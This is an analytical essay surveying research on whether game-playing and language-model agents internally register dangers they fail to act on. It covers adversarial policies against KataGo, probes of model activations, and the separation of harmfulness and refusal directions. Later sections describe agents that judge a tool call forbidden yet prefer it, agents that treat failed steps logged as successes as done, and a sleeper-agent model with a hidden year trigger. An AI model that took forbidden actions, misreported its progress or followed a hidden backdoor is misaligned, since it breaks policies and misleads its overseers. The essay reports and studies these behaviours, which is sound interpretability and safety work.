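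KataGo works much like AlphaZero, with a policy head and a value head that guide a tree search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against a frozen copy of it, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo. The attacker learned to lure KataGo into forming a cyclic group, surround the group and capture it. More search helped KataGo, but not enough:

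| Positions KataGo searches per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

When it searches 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Apart from this attack, the attacker plays so weakly that amateurs beat it. An expert player among the researchers learned the attack from the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without help from a computer.

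KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo could have saved its group at any point before move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, notes that KataGo's estimate can stay high for many moves after the game is beyond saving.

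The danger is therefore real and avoidable, and the actor does not respond to it. But the critic does not respond either until it is too late, so the first premise of the inference fails. KataGo's search relies on the value estimates, so the critic's mistake also helps cause the bad moves.

The 99% estimate may be fairly accurate for games between copies of KataGo, even though it is badly wrong against this attacker. The value head learned from games that KataGo played against itself, and an opponent with the same blind spot might fail to capture the group. Having two copies of KataGo play on from these positions would show how much of the error comes from the change of opponent.

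An agent can also avoid a danger without registering it. Partway through its training, the attacker used a different trick, which worked better against the latest version of KataGo than against an early one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early version was no better at judging the positions, but made more routine defensive moves when far ahead, some of which happened to save the group.

### Two boards that differ by one stone

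To find out where the error arises, Wang and colleagues ran the network without search and compared its activations on pairs of almost identical boards. In each pair, they broke or opened a cycle by changing the colour of one or two stones, or by moving one stone a single space. The change hardly affected anything else that mattered, including the best move, the liberty counts and whether the group could survive. A good value head should therefore give both boards about the same estimate, but many versions of KataGo gave very different estimates in the two pairs where the group could not survive.

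The network has about 40 layers, each with 256 channels that cover the whole board. At layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly across the entire board, with no comparable change in earlier layers. The same channels stood out when the researchers kept the board fixed and compared this network with a later version trained on cyclic positions.

These channels appear to respond to the cycle itself, or to something the network infers from it. Any two boards produce somewhat different activations, so the difference could also be the changed stone's effect carried forward through the layers. But the channels showed nothing unusual when the researchers moved a stone on a board where the cycle was already broken, which makes that explanation unlikely.

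That still does not make them a danger signal. Suppose a channel is "on" when it detects one of three things: a loop, a group that the network treats as safe, or a group that is really in danger. If the network treats every cyclic group as safe, the channel should behave as follows:

| Board | Loop | Treated as safe | Really in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomed group, complete loop | on | on | on |
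| Doomed group, broken loop | off | off | on |
| Safe group, complete loop | on | on | off |
| Safe group, incomplete loop | off | on | off |

A danger signal would not change within either pair of boards, because the group's fate is the same on both. The channels at layer 26 did change, strongly when the group was doomed and more weakly when it was safe. This fits a signal that the group is safe better than the other two. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that the difference is weaker for the safe group because it would survive with or without the illusion that the cycle creates. However, they tested only one safe pair, and the loop on its second board was incomplete but could still close. The network may treat a nearly complete loop as a loop, which would also weaken the difference.

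If the channels do signal safety, the network is wrongly registering safety rather than registering a danger and failing to act on it. David Wu, KataGo's creator, has suggested that this error could arise because the network counts the same liberties more than once. Information about a group may travel around the loop as it spreads through the network, and when it returns to its starting point, the network cannot detect that it has already counted it. The network might then treat a group with three liberties as though it had six or nine.

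KataGo's input also includes liberty counts, so the network receives information about how close a group is to capture, but this does not correct its policy or its value estimate. The board contains everything relevant to a Go position, so a sufficiently powerful probe could compute the capture even if the network had not. A network must therefore do more than receive the facts needed to calculate a danger in order to register it.

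To help settle what the channels do, a researcher could copy their activations from the board with the broken loop into a run on the board with the complete one. If KataGo's estimated chance of winning fell sharply, the channels would be helping to cause the false confidence. If it did not change, they might only be a by-product. Wang and colleagues caution that the problem may not start at layer 26, because the versions trained on cyclic positions already differ noticeably from the others by around layer 21.

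The other test is to train a simple probe on ordinary groups to predict capture from the network's activations, then try it on equal numbers of doomed and safe cyclic groups. If the probe could tell them apart while the value head still gave a 99% chance of winning, and a similar probe on the raw board could not, the network would be representing a danger that neither output uses. If the probe made the same mistakes as the value head, the test would provide no evidence of hidden knowledge.

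### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using cyclic positions to start 0.08% of the program's self-play games. This largely stopped the original attacker. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against a repaired network that searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each. These are the results when the defended program searched 65,536 positions per move:

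| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Self-play from hand-picked cyclic positions (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 42% |
| A vision transformer instead of convolutional layers | 78% |

A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, whereas convolutional layers combine information from neighbouring points. The transformer's failure suggests that convolutional layers are not the main cause. Tseng and colleagues think the more likely cause is self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that share its weaknesses.

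One of their new attacks does not need a cyclic group. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops it from capturing back. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about this work, a KataGo developer says that changing the version of the rule in these positions does not change the network's predictions. This is direct evidence that neither the policy head nor the value head is sensitive to the rule here. The input marks the moves that the rule forbids, but according to the developer, the rule matters so rarely in normal games that the network has not learned when it does.

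Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that alternates between convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from the original attack, the attack's probability of success fell from 70.44% to 23.91%, and the mean squared error of the value estimate on cyclic positions fell from 2.58 to 1.07. If the scale runs from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, as in AlphaZero, a value head that always output 0 would have an error of 1, so the improved estimates were still poor. The networks were also fairly small and had learned from human games, and a newly trained attacker might do better against them. As of late 2026, no published defence appears to have withstood attackers trained specifically to beat it.

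### Winning moves with a losing forecast

KataGo's two heads fail together, but *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) reports positions where AlphaZero's policy head is right and its value head is wrong. The researchers trained agents on Tic-Tac-Toe, a 4 by 4 version of it, and Connect Four. They could compare each value estimate with the true result under perfect play because computers have solved all three games.

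A check of every legal Tic-Tac-Toe position showed that agents that played perfectly in matches sometimes had badly wrong value estimates. The error is the squared difference between the estimate and the true result, so predicting a certain loss in a won position gives the maximum error of 4. The reported figures imply that about 4% of positions had an error above 3. In one example, the policy head picks a winning move while the value head predicts a loss.

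In that position the agent is about to win, so its low value estimate is wrong. If a researcher applied the reasoning from the saw example, the agent would seem to be ignoring a danger, because the policy continues despite the low estimate.

The errors were largest in positions that the agents had rarely or never visited during training. Search steers training games towards good moves, so the agents get little practice in positions that only bad moves lead to. Search can also hide the errors, because in such short games it can often reach the end and use the actual result instead of the value head's estimate.

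Grupen and colleagues also measured how much the two heads disagree. They read the value head after each legal move and used softmax to turn the readings into a set of move probabilities, q. They then compared these with the agent's own move probabilities, p, using a standard measure called the KL divergence:

D = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)).

This score is above zero even when both heads are perfect. Suppose a Connect Four player has seven possible moves, one that wins and six that lose. A perfect value head gives +1 after the winning move and −1 after the others, so q for the winning move is e/(e + 6/e) ≈ 0.55. If the agent is certain to play that move, D = ln(1/0.55) ≈ 0.59, although the heads agree on which move is best. This may partly explain why agents trained from random starting positions had very accurate value heads but higher disagreement scores than ordinary agents.

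Two changes to training together reduced the average value error on unfamiliar Tic-Tac-Toe positions from 1.44 to 0.64. First, the agent chose some of its training moves from the value-based probabilities, q. Second, for each position it met, it also trained on the rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copy whose value estimate differed most from the original's.

For the two larger games, they collected late positions where ordinary AlphaZero's value estimates were badly wrong, which they found by making agents play the moves they rated worst:

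| Game | Positions | Value error, ordinary training | Value error, new training | D, ordinary training | D, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 Tic-Tac-Toe | 10,241 | 2.63 | 1.20 | 1.41 | 0.327 |
| Connect Four | 52,768 | 2.36 | 1.29 | 0.975 | 0.425 |

The comparison is biased towards the new method, because the researchers selected positions that ordinary AlphaZero got wrong. Even so, the new agents' average error on these positions was above 1, so rating every position a draw would have given a smaller error.

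### When robust training distorts the values

Robust training, which teaches an agent to keep the same preferred action when someone slightly alters its input, can make the agent's value estimates less reliable. *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2026) studies the effect of this training on Atari agents that estimate the value of each action and take the highest-rated one. These agents have no separate actor, so the study does not measure a gap between an actor and a critic. It tests how well agents rate the actions they reject, which matters for deciding whether a danger was avoidable.

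Korkmaz let the agents play but, at a random share of steps, forced them to take the action they rated second or the one they rated lowest. The table gives the resulting loss of score, averaged over all shares from none of the steps to all of them, where 1 would be a complete loss:

| Game | Ordinary agent, second-rated action | Ordinary agent, lowest-rated action | Robust agent, second-rated action | Robust agent, lowest-rated action |
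|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.191 | 0.398 | 0.449 | 0.311 |
| RoadRunner | 0.247 | 0.393 | 0.414 | 0.345 |
| Freeway | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.351 | 0.241 |

For the ordinary agents, the lowest-rated action did more harm than the second-rated one, as it should. For the robust agents, the second-rated action did more harm in all three games, so they ranked the rejected actions wrongly. The robust agents also gave their preferred actions higher values than the ordinary agents did, although both kinds earned similar scores. Korkmaz reports similar problems with another robust training method in *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*.

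One of Korkmaz's proofs shows how robust training can reward inflated values. Suppose two actions have true values of 0.005 and 0. A tiny change to the input could reverse their estimated order. Raising the estimates to 0.8 and 0.7 makes the choice more stable and keeps the right action on top, but the better action's estimate is then 160 times its true value. An agent like this could choose well even when its prospects were poor and its value estimates were high.

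*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Chang, 2026) describes a related problem in simulated control tasks, where an adversary disturbs the agent during training. In algorithms that use two critics to estimate the same quantity, the disturbances make the critics disagree more. This disagreement is a useful sign that at least one estimate is unreliable. Agreement is less reassuring, particularly under Chang's method, which trains the critics to agree. Separately trained networks can also share a mistake. For example, human players have used the cyclic attack to beat several other Go programs.

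### Which output is wrong

A gap between the actor and the critic does not show which of them is right:

| | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Actor right | A well-trained agent | AlphaZero picks a winning move but predicts a loss |
| Actor wrong | An agent ignores a danger that its critic registers | KataGo leaves a cyclic group to die and predicts a win |

A researcher needs to know what would happen to tell an ignored danger from a false alarm. Searching for disagreement would miss KataGo's blind spot because its policy and value heads make the same mistake.

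Whether the policy or the value estimate is more likely to be wrong probably depends on how the agent learned. Each position gives AlphaZero's policy head a training target for every move but gives its value head only a single number, which may give the policy head an advantage. In the Atari agents that Aitchison and Sweetser measured, the critic's training signal was much less noisy than the actor's, so the critic may be more reliable there.

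## Language models whose internal states hold facts their moves ignore

Language models trained with GRPO have no critic, so researchers usually study what such a model registers by training a probe on its activations and comparing the probe's predictions with the model's actions.

### Training without a critic

For each question x, GRPO samples a group of G answers, scores them, and subtracts the group's average from each score:

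A(x, yᵢ) = R(x, yᵢ) − (1/G) Σⱼ R(x, yⱼ).

If two of eight answers are correct and each correct answer earns 1 point, the average is 0.25. The correct answers get an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25. The average replaces a critic's estimate at the start of an answer, but the training program calculates it from finished answers, and no part of the network learns to predict it. Training without a critic takes far fewer resources, because PPO's critic is usually another large language model. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the critic roughly doubles the resources needed for training.

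When a language model has no critic, a probe can take its place, but it provides weaker evidence. Training pushes a critic to use whatever information helps it predict reward, so if its estimate falls near a saw, the critic is using the saw or something that appears with it. A probe is trained to predict labels the researcher chooses, and it can succeed even if no part of the model uses that information.

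### Probes that predict success

Choi and colleagues built a probe that is nearly a critic. It predicts the average reward for a question from the model's activations at the end of the question and the end of one sampled answer, along with measures of how uncertain the model was about each word. The probe was about as accurate as a separately trained critic, and often more accurate, though the critic was not given the activations from the sampled answer. The researchers then used the probe's predictions in place of the group average during training.

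In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026), a similar probe could predict whether a model would solve a problem from fewer than 1% of a layer's units. Zeroing the most important 1% in one early layer at a time cut a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%. Zeroing random units left it at 74.6%. The model evidently needs the important units, but it may need them to do the mathematics rather than to predict success. Xu and colleagues also warn that some of these units may simply have unusually large activations.

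Other probes predict whether an agent will fail at a multi-step task. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), a probe on an agent in a simulated online shop had an AUC of 0.59 after one round and 0.90 after three. AUC is the probability that the probe rates a random failed run as more likely to fail than a random successful run, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe can do well just by recognising hard tasks. To control for this, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) also tests probes on different runs of the same task.

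A probe can also predict a failure without showing that the agent registered a danger. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) gave a web-browsing agent a list of the actions available on each page. About a third of the actions it chose were not on the list. For example, it often tried to use a search box on a page that had none. A probe predicted these errors with an AUC of 0.80 before the agent wrote anything, but it may have been detecting the agent's plan to search rather than information that the box was missing. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the errors and spoiled 7% of the valid actions, so the direction affects behaviour. Much of this effect disappeared when the researchers slightly changed how the prompt listed the actions.

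### Impossible boards in tic-tac-toe

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, compared what language models represent with the moves they choose in tic-tac-toe, a game simple enough to analyse completely. They used GRPO to train three small models, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, to play it. After training, the best of them, Qwen2.5 1.5B, chose an optimal move 75.6% of the time, up from 8.0%.

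Nagar and Tan also showed the models boards that no legal game can produce. Linear probes distinguished these from legal boards with an AUC of 1.00 at every layer, but the models kept proposing ordinary moves. They describe this as information that the models represent but do not act on.

The models had no reason to act on the fact that a board was impossible, however. They could answer only with numbers that stood for moves, and training never rewarded them for pointing out an impossible board. Nagar and Tan concede that ordinary play was the expected result. The premise that a better action exists is therefore false here, and the models were right to ignore the impossible board, as an agent is right to ignore a saw behind glass.

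The perfect score is also less impressive because a probe can detect some impossible boards by counting pieces. Players alternate, so a board with five X's and one O is impossible. Nagar and Tan acknowledge that such differences partly explain the result. The probe also worked perfectly before reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning did not create the information.

Threats are more relevant to danger, because a player who fails to block one loses. The researchers sorted boards by strategic situation, such as "must block" or "guaranteed win". Probes on a middle layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B identified the situation with an AUC of only 0.686 before training and 0.684 after it. A more flexible probe reached 0.75 before training and 0.73 after it. The models therefore represent threats only weakly, even though they perfectly represent a fact that is irrelevant to danger. This is nearly the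 opposite of the pattern we would need to see if the models registered a danger and ignored it.

These figures average over all the categories, so they don't show how well the models represent threats specifically. The "must block" category also includes boards where the opponent has two ways to win and blocking one doesn't prevent the loss, so it mixes avoidable dangers with unavoidable ones. The probes also read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes out its reasoning. In one published example, that reasoning lays out a plan to force a win, although the plan has the opponent reply on a square that is already taken. Since the written reasoning can include attempts to look ahead, the model might represent a threat only once it starts writing.

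Nagar and Tan used activation patching on 100 pairs of boards to find where the network selects a move. The boards in each pair differed in the position of one opposing piece, which changed the best move. When the researchers ran the model on one board but copied in activations from the other at layer 25 of 28, it played the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without patching. Activations from an unrelated board transferred that board's move in only 12 cases, and patching at layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect.

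The patch shows that the late activations at the answer position largely determine the move. But these activations are so close to the output that the patch may have copied a move the model had already chosen, rather than the facts behind the choice. The researchers also didn't patch in "must block" or "impossible board" separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses either fact.

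### Playing badly against a predictable opponent

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The main comparison used a repeated game in which each player chooses A or B. The prompt gave the payoffs and the moves so far, but not the opponent's fixed probability of choosing A, which clearly matters to the model's choice. Linear probes estimated this probability from the activations just before the model chose its move.

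The researchers then calculated the best response to the probe's estimate. Suppose playing A scores 8 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while playing B scores 4 and 6. If the probe estimates a 70% chance that the opponent will play A, then A has an expected score of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 points, and B has 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6. A model that plays A only 60% of the time has an expected score of 5.56.

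Best responses to the probes' estimates earned more than the models' own play in about 95% of games. That figure exaggerates the gap, because a model that gives any probability to the worse move falls slightly short of the best response. Average payoffs are more informative. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best response to the opponent's true strategy scores 100, Llama scored 34.4. The published figures imply a score of about 97.5 for the best response to the probe's estimate. The conclusion also held when the researchers counted only each model's most probable move.

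This gap is large, but not all of it comes from the model failing to use what it knows about the opponent. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so in about half of such games one move is better whatever the opponent does. In the paper's example game, B always has the higher payoff. A model that plays A there is failing to compare the payoffs in its prompt, regardless of what it knows about the opponent.

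The models also favoured the letter A. When A was the best response, they often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was best, they gave B a much lower probability. They still favoured the letter A when the researchers changed the order of the options.

The probes may also not have found anything the model had worked out. As a control, Sobotka and colleagues trained equally simple predictors on the game information in the prompt. These predicted the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probes did, since counting past moves gives a good estimate. They did much worse on harder quantities, such as the game's equilibrium strategies, but the payoff comparison relied on the opponent's strategy. Asking the models directly gives better evidence. Their stated estimates were less accurate than the probes' but would also have supported better play.

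Steering a model's activations along the probe's direction moved its play towards what it would do against the corresponding opponent in about 70% of trials, modestly above the 50% expected by chance. Stating the probe's estimate in the prompt changed the models' moves much more but did not reliably improve their payoffs. The difficulty is therefore at least partly in turning an estimate into a good move, not only in getting the estimate to the part of the network that chooses.

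### A failed step that the log calls a success

*Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) compares inputs that differ in a single fact, much like the test of matched frames with and without a saw. It studies small, fast models that make an agent's routine decisions, such as whether to stop or to buy something. The input contains the agent's log of its own actions and a description of the current screen. In one example, the task is to turn on Wi-Fi. According to the log, the agent has done so, but the screen shows that Wi-Fi is still off. The model gave stopping a probability of 0.65, while a probe on its activations put the chance that the step had worked near zero.

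The researchers tested four models on phone tasks, household tasks in a text game, and online shopping. When a step had failed but was logged as a success, the models still stopped, moved on or bought the item in 53–100% of cases. Changing the screen to show success, with the log entry unchanged, multiplied the probability of that decision by at most about 1.27 (an increase of 0.24 in log-probability). The decision therefore depended little on whether the step had succeeded.

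The phone tasks provide the most useful probe results. The researchers could probe the activations of three models. When every log claimed success, these models' outputs distinguished real successes from failures with an AUC of 0.51–0.61, while the probes reached 0.74–0.79. In a broader set that included logs without the claim, a classifier trained on the text alone reached 0.59 and the probes 0.77–0.80, so the outcome was easier to read from the networks' activations than from their input. In the other two settings, the probes and the text classifier both scored 1.00. In the household game, for instance, the classifier only had to detect the words "Nothing happens."

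Patching showed that the screen's influence reached the point of decision by the middle layers, but the log's influence dominated in the last layers, similar to the late override in the chess network. The researchers also used the probe to block decisions when it indicated that a step had failed. In live tests with deliberately introduced failures, this raised task success by 18.7 percentage points in the household game, 5.0 in the shop and 5.1 in a phone simulator. They report an advantage over randomly blocking the same share of decisions only for the shop and the phone simulator.

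These models are close to an example of an agent that registers an avoidable mistake without acting on it. The mistake is usually stopping too soon or buying the wrong item. The researchers added the probe themselves, and the study has no value estimate to show that any part of the model treats the failed step as bad.

### Harmful requests and refusals

A harmful request gives a model something to avoid, and the model can always avoid it by declining. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* whether models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from their refusal of it. The two usually go together, so the researchers also collected harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it declined.

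They read the activations at two positions, the last word of the request and the end of the full prompt, which includes some formatting after the request. At each position they located the centre of the typical harmful requests, which the model declined, and the centre of the typical harmless ones, which it accepted. They then checked which centre the exceptions were closer to:

| Request | At the end of the request | At the end of the full prompt |
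|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but accepted | Closer to harmful requests | Closer to accepted requests |
| Harmless, but declined | Closer to harmless requests | Closer to declined requests |

The earlier position therefore mainly reflects whether the request is harmful, and the later one whether the model will refuse. The directions for harmfulness and refusal were also quite different. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

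To test what each direction does, Zhao and colleagues followed a request with a question about whether it could cause harm. When the request was harmless, pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is better evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that changing the harmfulness representation changes the model's judgement of harm.

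Pushing models' internal states along the harmfulness direction made the models decline harmless requests, so they do generally use this information. When a model accepts a harmful request, the signal may be present but too weak to produce a refusal, much like the weakened face recognition in Farah's network. An internal state can be closer to the harmful group than to the harmless one even when the signal is below full strength.

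*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports a related pattern in some models that reason before answering. A probe's refusal score stays high during the reasoning, then drops sharply just before the answer. The probe measures whether a refusal is coming, not whether the model judges the request harmful, so the drop may reflect a change in the model's choice and is not evidence that the model still registers the harm. *HARC* (2026) trains models to link the harmfulness and refusal directions more closely, and reports that this improves safety without reducing general ability.

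### Agents that judge an action unsafe and still prefer it

*Mind the GAP* (2026) describes agents that refuse a request in their text but make the forbidden tool call anyway. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked inside three models for the cause of a similar mismatch. Each scenario described a task, some facts and several possible tool calls, one of which would work but break a stated policy, such as one on consent or on who may receive data. One version of the prompt asked the model whether to allow or block that call, and another asked it to choose its next action.

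The researchers counted how often a model correctly judged that the call should be blocked but still preferred it to the alternatives. They also trained probes on activations from the first version of the prompt and applied them, without retraining, to activations from the second:

| Model | Judged "block" but preferred the call | Best probe AUC when choosing an action |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 60 | 0.875 |
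| Gemma3-27B | 60 of 60 | 0.840 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 35 of 60 | 0.756 |

The probes worked on kinds of policy that were not in their training data, so they did not just memorise particular rules. Information about which calls were forbidden was still readable when the models chose an action. But the probe scores come from different scenarios from the 60 in the table, and each is the best result from any layer, so they don't establish that the information was readable in the cases where a model preferred the forbidden call.

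Chen and colleagues next looked for the direction that most strongly pushed each model's judgement towards "block", and the direction that most strongly pushed its choice away from the forbidden call. At the standard strength, the judgement direction affected the choice of action only 1.0–3.6% as much as the action direction did. Comparing both effects on the same output avoids the scale problem that made the two Atari maps hard to compare.

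The researchers found the same separation when the judgement and the choice were part of one text. A push along the judgement direction just before the word "BLOCK" made that judgement much more likely, but it had no reliable effect on the later choice beyond that of a random push. The researchers kept "BLOCK" in the text whatever the push did, so the push may have added little to the verdict already there.

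These experiments show that the internal causes of the judgement have little effect on the choice, but the choice could still depend on the policy in another way. The direction that produces the word "BLOCK" may differ from the one the probe reads. The table also records only which call the model preferred, and a policy might have weakened that preference without reversing it. Comparing how strongly each model prefers the same call when the policy allows it and when the policy forbids it would measure any such change.

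Adding an explicit "BLOCK" cue to the prompt strongly changed the models' preferences, so they could evidently use a warning to choose differently when it was in the text. This case is closer to an ignored danger than the impossible boards were, because a safer action was available and the models could respond to a reason for choosing it.

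## What would show that an agent registers a danger it ignores

The language models that judged a tool call forbidden and then preferred it anyway seem to register a problem they do not act on, as does the platform agent that keeps running when its value estimate falls at a saw. But "register" can mean several things, and evidence that a system registers a danger in a weak sense is easy to mistake for evidence of a stronger one.

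### Three grades of registering

A danger is decodable if an outside observer can read it from the system's activations. It is used if some part of the system, such as the critic, relies on it to produce an output. It is available if it also reaches the part that chooses actions, in a form that part can already respond to.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the platform agent's shared trunk, and it detects saws in 95% of new frames. This shows that saws are decodable. They are also used if removing the saw direction from the trunk stops the critic's estimate from falling. They are available if strengthening that direction makes the agent jump with no change to the actor's weights. In that case, the agent's usual signal must have been too weak, or something else outweighed it.

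The word "already" matters because the actor receives the pixels of a saw in any agent that sees the whole screen. Without that word, every visible danger would count as available to every such agent, including one with random weights.

For some purposes, a danger only needs to be decodable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a "sleeper agent", a language model that behaves normally when its prompt gives the year as 2023 but follows a hidden harmful policy when the year is 2024. Researchers built a linear detector from prompts that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, and it recognised the harmful mode with an AUC above 0.99. An operator could use such a detector as an alarm even if the model did not use the same information.

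The claim that an agent ignores a danger requires more than decodability. If a saw is only decodable, training never connected it to anything the agent does, and "the agent ignores saws" means little more than "the agent never learned about saws". An agent ignores a danger in the ordinary sense only if the danger is available. This difference probably also affects the repair, because strengthening a signal may be enough if the danger is available, but otherwise the actor needs retraining.

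### Representation and use

Philosophers debate when an internal state represents something rather than merely varying with it. On Fred Dretske's account, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) summarises it, a state represents a fact if, at the end of the state's learning period, it carried the information that the fact held. After that period, the state can be wrong. If CoinRun's saw detector responded reliably to saws by the end of training, it still represented a saw when it responded to the crouching player, and so misrepresented the scene. To apply this account, a researcher has to examine the levels the agent trained on as well as the frame where it fails.

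In Ruth Millikan's account, what a signal represents depends on those who use it. *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The monkey that calls is the producer, and the monkeys that respond are the consumers. Each call represents the situation in which the consumers' response would help them survive, which is the presence of a leopard, an eagle or a snake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that teleological theories in general make content depend at least partly on the functions of the systems that produce or use a representation.

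On this account, the consumer of the critic's output in an actor-critic agent is the training algorithm, whose adjustments to the actor are appropriate when the output matches the expected reward. An output of 0.45 therefore represents a modest expected reward, whether the cause is a saw or a collapsing floor. If anything in the network represents the saw, it is an activation in the trunk, whose consumers are the actor and critic heads.

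Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns ideas like these into tests for whether a pattern of activations in a neural network represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and it must be possible in principle for the pattern to misrepresent the property. A successful probe satisfies the first criterion. The second requires an intervention that removes the information and makes the system perform worse. Harding draws partly on Nicholas Shea, who holds that for a component to count as a representation, the information it carries must help explain how the system performs a task that selection or learning has made robust.

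Some accounts hold that a state represents a saw only because the system uses that state. These accounts make it hard to explain how a system could represent a saw but ignore the danger, because ignoring it would seem to mean not using the state.

A system that ignores a danger when choosing actions may still use the information for something else. Harding's criteria are relative to a task, so the same activations could represent a saw for predicting reward but not for choosing an action. The critic's response would then meet the criteria for predicting reward, and the claim that the agent ignores the saw would be about how it chooses actions.

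A different solution relies on what the system could do. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances.

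Yetman illustrates the conditions with a map of Toronto. Someone who can only use the map to soak up spilled milk cannot exploit its information about the streets. The map also carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but it does not represent the ink, because nobody uses that information to navigate. A saw that is merely decodable is in much the same position as the ink. A traveller who holds the map the wrong way round will reliably get lost but still has a map, so bad behaviour alone does not show that a representation is missing.

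An agent ignores a danger when it fails to use information about the danger that it normally uses. For example, it would use its saw direction to jump over ordinary saws but fail to use it at a saw in an unusual place. Its record with ordinary saws would show that the information is available, and the failure would show that it went unused this time. This suggests that the best place to look for an ignored danger is in agents that usually avoid the hazard.

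Yetman objects to making representation relative to a task, because having a map should help to explain any trip across the city. That is a reasonable demand on a general theory, but the task-relative answer is more informative for an ignored danger, because we need to explain the difference between predicting the danger and acting on it.

### Whether the critic's estimate belongs to the agent

Even if the critic uses information about a saw, people disagree about whether that makes it something the agent knows.

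One reason for counting the critic as part of the agent is its role in training. Its estimates determined which of the actor's choices became more probable, and in many agents its errors helped shape the trunk. *Human preferences as RL critic values*, a forum post, goes further, proposing that human values may largely be the output of a critic, an estimate of future reward built on abstract concepts. In an artificial system with a similar design, the critic would be a convenient place to read or edit what the system values. On this view, a low estimate at a saw is close to the agent's own assessment that the saw is bad.

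The case against treating actor-critic disagreement as evidence of an ignored danger is that deleting the critic of an ordinary actor-critic agent after training changes none of its actions. If a flight recorder stores the fact that an aircraft is losing height, but the pilots' instruments do not show it, we would not say that the pilots ignored a warning. The critic's estimate is a similar record, because the actor does not use it to choose actions.

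A commenter on the post raised a version of this objection. Heroin would strongly excite almost anyone's reward system, yet people who have never tried it can firmly prefer to avoid it. The commenter argued that this preference is stored in the actor and results from the critic's responses over the person's life. The author agreed that the actor controls much of behaviour, especially habits, but replied that the critic probably holds some of the same information and updates faster. The author also argued that the critic directly controls behaviour when a person imagines an outcome before acting, because it estimates how good that outcome would be.

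The heroin example is about what a person wants, whereas the question here is whether an agent has information about a danger it ignores. A critic's output can be good evidence of what the agent's trunk detects even if it is poor evidence of the agent's preferences.

Another forum exchange bears more directly on the question of information. It concerned an imagined agent that learned to earn money by doing tasks and might later be able to counterfeit it. One participant argued that a value function only outputs a large or small number for each state, so whether it "knows" about counterfeit money hardly matters. The other replied that predicting reward from a state draws on what the agent represents about that state, which is a kind of knowing. If the agent's model of the world includes printing money, the value function should receive that feature too.

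The two participants also disagreed about how much of the critic's assessment ends up in the actor. The one who had defended the critic's knowledge pointed out that the actor does not consult the critic when choosing actions. If the agent never counterfeited money in training, the critic never gave feedback on counterfeiting, so a high estimate for it would not make the actor more likely to do it. The other participant expected the critic's errors to affect the actor more broadly. If a critic overvalues blue diamonds, training will favour actions that obtain them, and a sufficiently capable actor might later paint other diamonds blue.

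The same disagreement applies to a saw of an unfamiliar shape. A low estimate from the critic for such a saw has never influenced the actor, so the actor will jump only if what it learned from ordinary saws carries over. Either could happen, and neither participant proposed an experiment to find out which does.

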